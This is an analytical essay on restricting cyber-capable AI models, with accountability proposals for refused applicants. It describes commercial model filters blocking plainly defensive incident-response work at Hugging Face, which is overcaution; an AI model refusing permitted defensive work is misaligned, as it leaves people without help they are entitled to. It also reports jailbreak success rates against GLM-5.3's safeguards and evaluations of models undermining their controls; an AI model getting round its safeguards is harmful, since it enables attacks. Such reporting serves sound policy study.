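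Jaya Baloo of AISLE told Help Net Security that policymakers wrongly think attackers and defenders start from similar positions. Defenders are always short of time, people and tools, while attackers rarely have to wait for budget or purchasing approval. Baloo fears that restrictions will end up "slowing defenders more effectively than adversaries". She advises security chiefs to assume that attackers already have capable models and to avoid depending on a handful of AI suppliers.

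A writer at Lawfare similarly calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to put more effort into securing public and private systems.

### The responders at Hugging Face

Schneier and Ng both rely on the case of Hugging Face, which OpenAI models under test broke into in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted a model to reconstruct the timeline, extract traces that identify the intruder, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

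None of this involves attacking anyone, but the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, all of which the staff had to send to the model. They tried commercial models first, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the credentials in the log never left the company. Fortune (2026) reported that this choice of model got even more attention than the attack.

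The case shows that a filter can block plainly defensive work when responders most need help. But it can't establish how often this happens, because nobody counted the responders elsewhere who got the help they asked for.

It is also unclear whether Hugging Face needed an open model or just a better exemption. Vetted access exists for this kind of work, and Hugging Face does not mention having it. Schneier guesses that the company was excluded because of its French origins, but offers no evidence. An exemption would have stopped the blocking, but staff would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

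GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough to read logs. This weakens Schneier's claim that defenders need the most capable models, at least for that task. It weakens the case for the block just as much, because the filters withheld help that anyone could get by downloading a model.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its business is sharing open models, so it had a commercial reason to make a stronger claim. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, which is easy for a company full of AI engineers but much harder for a small hospital.

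### What delay is worth

A restriction that fails to stop a hostile state can still keep a tool from a ransomware gang for several months. Baloo accepts this and compares restricted models to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may buy time.

Restriction probably matters most for less skilled attackers, because a state can build its own tools. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. A private AI agent could help criminals with many tasks at once, letting a few people supervise a team of hacking agents. If Saxe is right, a cheap, fairly good model that no company can monitor is more worrying than the best model. Restricting Mythos doesn't stop criminals from using such a model once it exists, but keeping fairly good models on monitored servers for longer would help.

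Price matters too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that one long attempt to take over a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

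DeepSeek's model made the cheapest attempt but got less far into the network than Opus 4.5 did. Still, a gang that tried a thousand poorly defended targets would pay about $1,200 at DeepSeek's price and $85,000 at Anthropic's, and it would need only a few successes.

Delay can also help people who fix nothing. A hospital that nobody attacks between April and August has benefited, even if its software is no safer in September. So the eventual failure of controls isn't enough to support Schneier's claim that they are futile.

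The two sides therefore disagree about how long a restricted model stays ahead of freely available ones, and how much defenders fix in that time.

### When a head start helps

Suppose selected defenders get a model some months before attackers have anything as good. The defenders find serious flaws at one steady rate, and the software's owners patch them at another.

| Lead | Found per month | Patched per month | Found during the lead | Patched during the lead | Still open when attackers catch up |
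|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100 | 80 | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| 6 months | 100 | 10 | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| 6 months | 200 | 10 | 1,200 | 60 | 1,140 |
| 12 months | 100 | 10 | 1,200 | 120 | 1,080 |

If owners can patch 80 flaws a month, a six-month head start works well, because they can fix 480 of 600 flaws before attackers get access to the model. If they can patch only 10 a month, 540 flaws remain, and fixing those would take another four and a half years. At that rate, a better model that finds twice as many flaws would not lead to more fixes. Doubling the head start would allow 60 more, but it would also keep the model from everyone else for another six months.

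The backlog doesn't make the software more dangerous by itself, since the flaws were there before anyone found them. But a list of 540 open flaws would be valuable to an attacker who stole it. The owners can also limit the danger by fixing the worst flaws first. If only 50 of the 600 would let someone take over a system, 60 patches could cover all of them.

The table leaves out organisations that don't have the model. Suppose an open release would have let 20 more companies each patch 10 flaws a month in their own code. They would have patched 1,200 flaws in six months, far more than in any of the restricted cases, although attackers would have been searching the same code throughout. Baloo's position makes most sense if many excluded organisations could fix their software quickly. If most would take months to install a patch, an early release would mainly help attackers.

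### How long the lead lasts

AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. It estimated that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), which tests models for the US government, reached a similar result for one of the open models. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI then found that the next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, outperformed GLM-5.2.

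AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the much larger jump that came with Mythos Preview. In August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly did. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic's staff tested GLM-5.3 and published the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to Vonk's summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6, a difference too small to mean much. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 took full control in none.

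| Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's exploit tests | Just under 5 months |

The last gap runs from Anthropic's announcement in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so Glasswing's first members had a little under five months. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later. The forecast may still prove right about many companies, but attackers need only one such model.

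AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short tasks, because it has fewer networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. It also did little to improve the open models' performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an obvious interest in showing that a dangerous model was publicly available, but its result fits the gaps that two governments measured for earlier models.

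Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview also took two weeks to patch on average, so the partners had time for about one round of fixes.

After that, attackers faced few obstacles to using the model. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. None of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the price of removing the safeguards at about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

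The damage so far seems smaller than the warnings implied. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does, but only slightly, because investigators often take longer than a month to trace an attack and may never learn which model an attacker ran in private.

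Schneier is therefore about right that the lead lasts only months. Whether a lead that short is useful depends on what defenders repair before it ends.

### How much defenders fixed

By 22 May, six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. Anthropic did not publish how many of the partners' flaws had been patched, but the partners seem to have moved quickly. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. In Mosk's comparison, the partners also disclosed far more flaws without taking longer to fix them. These companies have paid engineers and own the code, so they probably resemble the case with 80 patches a month.

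Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a very different experience. Alan Coopersmith copied the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard to a security mailing list (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures. The figures cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
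| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. The share of reports patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of open reports nearly tripled.

Most findings had not reached a maintainer. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

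In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws out of 26,153 findings. He checked the figures in late summer, at about the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so they show roughly what defenders' head start had achieved in open-source software by the time it ended.

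Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, less than half the dashboard's number. Schneier had complained in June that "almost none of them has been patched" and that Anthropic expected people to trust it about the details. Anthropic has since published some of those details in the ledger, but the mismatch with the dashboard shows that its patch counts are rough.

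Other parts of the criticism are weaker. The ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt that over 90 percent of reviewed findings were real. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when someone edits the details and the finding gets a new entry. A real finding can also duplicate a known flaw or be one the maintainer doesn't plan to fix.

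The backlog of 4,458 open reports may be less alarming than it sounds. Some of the flaws may already be fixed, because Anthropic can miss a patch that nobody announces, and many recent reports are still within the usual 90 days. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers unchecked, and Claude overrates severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent serious, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Even if only half the open reports matter, maintainers still have more than 2,000 to deal with.

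A rough calculation shows why maintainers struggle. Each project has about seven or eight reports. If each took two weeks to fix, handling them one after another would take a maintainer about 15 weeks, slightly more than the 90 days Anthropic normally allows. Many flaws are minor and quicker to fix, but maintainers also have other work and other people's reports to read.

Anthropic says maintainers face a deluge of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports. Baloo notes that the maintainer of curl announced a month's break from reviewing reports so they could return to development. Restricting Mythos doesn't protect maintainers from this, since people can write bad reports with any model. But giving everyone a better bug-finder wouldn't help either, unless they also sent working patches.

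The best evidence for wider access comes from companies fixing their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security to its business customers, those customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November, though the two groups may have fixed flaws of very different severity. Because Opus 4.7 ran on Anthropic's servers, this evidence supports giving many organisations a good tool more than it supports publishing the strongest model's weights.

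OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders after demonstrating an automated system that found and patched hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) takes a middle position, accepting that the restriction gives large vendors a useful head start. But O'Shei argues that those vendors depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets, and that the restriction leaves independent maintainers to cope with the vulnerability reports.

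The evidence so far supports O'Shei. Glasswing's lead was short, but it was long enough to help companies that could both find and fix flaws. Over the same months, many volunteers mostly ended up with a longer list of flaws to fix. If Anthropic and OpenAI want to justify restriction on the grounds that it gives defenders time, they need to put much more of their effort into patching, or pay others to do it.

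### Moonshot's decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies that publish a model's weights also make their own judgements about what is safe. On 23 October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the weights due by 4 November. It had removed cyberattack material from the model's training while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

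Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model without the cuts, and releasing it would have broken Moonshot's own rule. The cuts put it slightly behind DeepSeek's model, so they worked by that standard. But the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and an attacker who wanted a more capable model could use DeepSeek's.

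Moonshot chose which material counted as dangerous and how much skill was acceptable, as Anthropic does when it sets a filter. Moonshot's choice is harder to adjust for individual users. Anthropic can lift a filter for a hospital's security team and leave it on for everyone else, whereas Moonshot's cuts weaken the same model for defenders and attackers. Unlike Anthropic's customers, Moonshot's users can remedy this by retraining the model themselves without asking anyone, though attackers can do the same.

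The supply of strong open models also depends on a few companies, which may stop releasing them, and on those companies' governments. Baptista reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment, and it is unclear how it would apply to published weights. If China stopped its companies from publishing strong open models, attackers would wait longer for the next equivalent of Mythos, but a company in Hugging Face's position might have no open model good enough to read its logs.

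## Ways to hold the companies to account

If strong open models become scarce, a defender whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns down will have fewer alternatives, so it will matter more whether the refusal was fair. A properly accountable company would publish its criteria, tell people why it refused them, and have someone other than the original decision-maker hear their appeals. It would also provide a remedy to anyone it wrongly refused and let outsiders check some of its decisions.

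The present schemes do best on published criteria and badly on almost everything else.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed lists of evidence, but no longer any grounds for refusal | Four broad factors |
| Reasons for refusal | No promise to give any | Support staff could not explain failed checks in detail |
| Appeal to someone else | None mentioned. Applicants may reapply after seven days | None mentioned in the current rules, and none allowed in August |
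| Outside audit of access decisions | None announced | None announced |
| Remedy for a mistake | A new application | A new application |

OpenAI invites approved users to contact support if a filter blocks clearly defensive work. They can send the exact message, the request's ID and a short description of the task. Rejected applicants have no similar way to contest the decision.

One such applicant described the experience on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The researcher worked for a large company and already had vetted access from Anthropic. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI's system still reported that it couldn't verify them or that the account was ineligible. Four or five more attempts failed. Support staff couldn't change or explain the result. A colleague on the same team got access after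 a few tries on different devices.

The researcher blamed a bug, possibly triggered by first applying for the wrong kind of account. We have only the researcher's account of this, and the guess may be wrong. But if the researcher had known the reason, they could have fixed the application or stopped trying.

Someone without a large employer would probably find it even harder. Suppose the bug hunter from the earlier example, who reports flaws privately and has no public record, lives in Belgium and looks for invoice flaws in small shops' websites. Suppose also that both companies refuse this person vetted access without saying why. The proposals below would help the bug hunter in very different ways.

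### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic lets people appeal account bans. It reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), which means it reversed about 3.3 percent of the bans that people appealed. The rates were similar in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
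|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

These figures cover bans of every kind, including bans on people who opened an account from a country Anthropic does not serve. They leave out requests that a filter blocked and applications for vetted access that Anthropic refused. They also predate the Cyber Verification Program, so they don't show how the bug hunter's appeal would go.

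Even for bans, a low reversal rate can mean that the company rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely admits them. Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 people appealed, a rate of 3.3 percent. If 2,000 of those people deserved to win, it corrected 85 percent of the mistakes brought to it. If 20,000 deserved to win, it corrected less than 9 percent.

An outsider could tell these cases apart by reviewing a random sample of the roughly 50,300 appeals that failed. If the reviewer disagreed with 1 percent of the sampled decisions, about 500 people probably lost appeals they should have won. At 30 percent, the number would be about 15,000.

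Appeals amounted to less than 4 percent of bans, and the people who never appealed are harder to assess. Many of them presumably knew why Anthropic had banned them, but some may have thought an appeal was pointless.

Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the monitoring that leads to bans and also receives the appeals. Different members may do the two jobs, but the company doesn't promise this. An appeal to a colleague can still correct a simple error, such as a wrong location, but it is less likely to correct a rule that the whole team believes in.

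### Safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a counterpart for AI models to the safe harbours that system owners offer researchers. They asked AI companies to make two promises to people who test their models for flaws in good faith.

Under the legal promise, a company would not sue these researchers. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of service that forbade it. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

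The technical promise covers accounts, because a company can end a project by suspending the researcher's account, even if it never sues anyone. The company would try not to penalise good-faith work, offer a fair appeal when it did, and restore the accounts of people it had wrongly suspended.

Someone also has to decide what counts as good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. The proposal would take that power away from them.

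Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. Longpre and colleagues admit that their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do such research, so it misses anyone who was too worried to start. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of their proposal, which suggests that at least part of it is practical.

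However, the proposal was for people who study AI models, and the bug hunter wants to use a model to study a shop. Longpre and colleagues rely largely on judging researchers' conduct afterwards. That is reasonable when someone tests whether a chatbot will produce abusive text, but if a thief uses a model to collect a shop's invoices, a later finding of bad faith won't get them back. Also, only the shop can give someone permission to test it, not the AI company.

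The legal promise would therefore protect the bug hunter from a lawsuit by Anthropic but leave the filter on. The companies would give up little, since they could still sue people who broke the rules.

Longpre and colleagues' more helpful suggestion is that companies let universities, public bodies or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each partner would approve its own researchers, give them access through keys that the company could trace to that partner, and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's user data.

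If a Belgian university ran such a scheme, the bug hunter could show it the private reports they had sent to shops. The university could phone a shop to check whether a report was real. If the university approved the bug hunter, Anthropic would not need to reconsider its refusal.

Most of the burden would fall on the university, which would have to check strangers and take the blame if one turned out to be a thief. A cautious university would probably approve only its own staff and students, which would not help the bug hunter. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might choose very few partners or leave out those critical of them.

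### Accreditation by a professional body

Doctors and lawyers are registered with a professional body, so they don't have to persuade each hospital or court separately that they are qualified. A similar body could keep a register of security researchers. It would check applicants' identity and skill, make them agree to a code of conduct, and publish their names. AI companies would give everyone on the register a certain level of access. If a member misused it, the body would investigate and could remove them from the register, in which case every company would withdraw their access.

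Anthropic already accepts some outside credentials as evidence for Red Team Access, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or the OSCP certificate, which testers earn by breaking into practice systems. But it warns that having the right evidence "doesn't guarantee approval". Under a full accreditation scheme, the company would have to accept the accrediting body's decision unless it had specific evidence against the applicant.

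The bug hunter would know the requirements in advance and have to meet them only once. The body could also examine confidential reports, so years of unpublished work would count toward certification. Anthropic would have to change its rules for the bug hunter to get exploit development as well, because even certified individuals can't currently apply for Red Team Access.

Applicants would have to pay fees and study for months, which is a lot to ask of someone who finds flaws in their spare time. The main objection is that established firms could control the body and make it hard for newcomers to enter. Many good hackers are self-taught, and an exam that suits large consultancies could exclude them. The body could reduce this risk by accepting a record of verified reports instead of an exam.

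A thief could also pass an exam, so the power to remove members matters more than the certificate. But a body funded by its members' fees is likely to be weakest at removing them. Schneier's argument that professional training teaches restraint would be more convincing if the profession could expel people for ignoring that training.

### An independent appeals board

Someone in Belgium already has some of these rights against social media companies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they remove it or suspend an account for breaking their rules. The law firm Freshfields explains that users of online platforms can then ask the platform to review its decision under Article 20 or go to a certified outside body under Article 21. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services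 Act (DSA)*, platforms must review their decisions promptly.

These rights probably don't cover the refusal the bug hunter received. X's *Digital Services Act* lists the decisions its users can contest: removing or hiding something they posted, suspending their account, or cutting off their earnings, because X thought their content was illegal or against its terms. The bug hunter has posted nothing and still has an ordinary account. Someone whose vetted access Anthropic withdrew for breaking its rules would have a somewhat better argument, because the company would have ended part of a service they already had.

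The complaint rules in the EU's Digital Services Act might not cover a private request to a chat service for an exploit, because they are for platforms that spread users' content to the public. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat service, fall under the Act, without identifying them. Lawmakers could still copy the Act's complaints procedure to cover such requests.

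An appeals board for vetted access might work like this:

1. The company refuses the bug hunter and gives a short reason, such as "we could not confirm that you do security work".
2. The bug hunter sends in emails from three shops that fixed flaws after a report. An employee who did not make the first decision reviews the case.
3. If the company refuses again, the file goes to a board of security specialists and lawyers. They may see confidential evidence that the applicant can't.
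4. The board contacts the shops and rules within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks.

Of all the designs, this one helps an individual most directly. It is also expensive, because specialists have to read each file and keep its contents secure. The companies' strongest objection is that the board might order them to help someone they consider dangerous, and that the public would blame them if this person attacked a hospital. As a compromise, the board's findings could be binding only on facts, such as whether the shops' emails are real. The company could still refuse on grounds of danger, but would have to publish how often it did so after losing an appeal.

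Europe's experience suggests that a board that depends on companies' goodwill may not get enough cooperation. Match Group's *European Union Digital Services Act (DSA) Dispute Resolution Options* tells users that rulings by outside dispute bodies "aren't binding". In Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025), one of these bodies, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, complained that platforms did not cooperate enough. It named Facebook, Instagram and TikTok among those that had been slow to cooperate, and called YouTube the worst, according to Black Belt News Network. YouTube strongly disputed the findings because the centre had not reviewed all the disputed content. The centre was describing its own difficulties, so its account may be one-sided, but a board for vetted access would clearly need a legal right to see the files on the cases it reviews.

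### Auditing refusals

Appeals help only people who appeal. An audit can also find mistakes that affected people who gave up.

The company would give an auditor a complete list of its decisions, and the auditor would draw a random sample. Two reviewers would read each file separately, without knowing the company's decision, and judge whether the applicant met the published criteria. If they concluded that 40 of 400 refused applicants should have got access, the share of all refusals that were wrong would probably be between 7 and 13 percent.

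If each reviewer spent an hour on each file, this would take 800 hours, or about five months of one person's time. A company the size of Anthropic could easily afford it.

The auditor would also need to sample approvals. Otherwise the company could get a perfect result by approving everyone, including the thief. Reporting how often the two reviewers disagreed would also help. Saebo and colleagues found that experts don't always agree on what is safe, so some disagreement with the company's decisions would not prove that it had made mistakes.

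The auditor could also test for bias by submitting, with the company's permission, pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's country or in whether the applicant's product competes with Claude Security. The reviewers must not know which applications are tests. If they treated the two applications in a pair differently, they would have to explain why.

The same method would work for filters, though the auditor would need to ask some blocked users what they were doing, because the request alone often doesn't show it. Similarly, if the bug hunter's application contains only a passport and a paragraph about their work, the auditor can't tell whether they are honest. The auditor could establish whether the company followed its own rules, but not how many of the people it refused were thieves.

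Privacy is the main objection to audits. Applicants' files contain identity documents, and records of blocked requests may describe unpatched flaws. Auditors could work on the company's premises and publish only totals, but applicants would still have to trust more people with their data.

An audit would give the bug hunter access only if the company agreed to reopen the cases the auditor disputed. It might help later applicants more. If most of the disputed refusals involved people with no public record, the company would have good reason to accept other evidence from such applicants.

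### Could the outside evaluators do it?

Both companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models behaved as intended. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun this work.

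EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

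In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the subject of the agreements as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. These are all questions about what models do, and an evaluator could answer them without learning why OpenAI had refused any applicant.

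METR could probably take on access decisions at Anthropic if the company agreed. Amodei's pledge covers checking commitments, so Anthropic could publicly commit to applying its criteria consistently and then let METR see the files. But METR would need to hire people with different skills, because testing models doesn't prepare someone well to judge whether a small firm's client reference is genuine. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that evaluators in general need expertise suited to what they assess. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, and its staff have experienced a false block themselves.

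Independence is a bigger problem. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.

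Gyges is right that METR can't act as a regulator, but it could still count wrongful refusals and publish the number if it were willing to annoy the company hosting it. Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, but Accenture would be a bad choice to audit how OpenAI selects its Daybreak partners because it is one of them.

A company can also agree to less access than it promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An auditor of access decisions would need the same right, so that it could tell the public if the company had shown it only some of the files. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded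 Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

Even a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute needs permission to access new models, which limits its independence. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official defended the request as existing policy for the newest models from American companies.

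The institute later published tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not lose access for good, at least at OpenAI. An audit of refusals requires application files rather than early access to a model, and those files may be even harder for a foreign government to get. The files for Anthropic's Specialized Access would be the hardest, because US officials help review those applications and may have added secret information.

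### Duties in law

Companies can withdraw from any of these arrangements unless a law requires them to continue. Legislators could require any developer that offers vetted access to publish its criteria, give each refused applicant a reason within a set time, and have a different person review the decision on request. They could also require it to publish how many applicants it approves and refuses, and to keep its files for an outside auditor. A regulator would fine companies that ignored these duties.

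The regulator could leave decisions about access to the companies. If Anthropic refused the Belgian bug hunter without giving a reason, the regulator would order it to give one. If Anthropic then gave a reason and had a second person review the case, the bug hunter might still be denied access. But the bug hunter would know what evidence was missing, and an auditor could later check whether the company had treated similar people the same way.

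Most current proposals don't address how companies treat applicants they refuse. Anthropic, which has called for strong regulation, aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Brad Smith of Microsoft wants legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, which would restrict what companies may offer but not give a refused applicant a hearing. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and others pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't give applicants any rights either.

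Duties like these would take staff time, which would burden small developers more than Anthropic or OpenAI. A more serious objection is that a company could avoid the duties by accepting no applications. If every applicant had a right to reasons and a review, a company might go back to choosing its users privately, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and the bug hunter could not apply at all. The law would therefore have to cover invitations too, at least by making companies disclose whom they invited and on what criteria.

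An American law might protect only applicants in the United States, so the bug hunter would probably need the EU to act. The EU could impose such duties on companies that sell access in Europe, much as it did with the Digital Services Act. It would find it harder to force an American company to offer its most capable model there.
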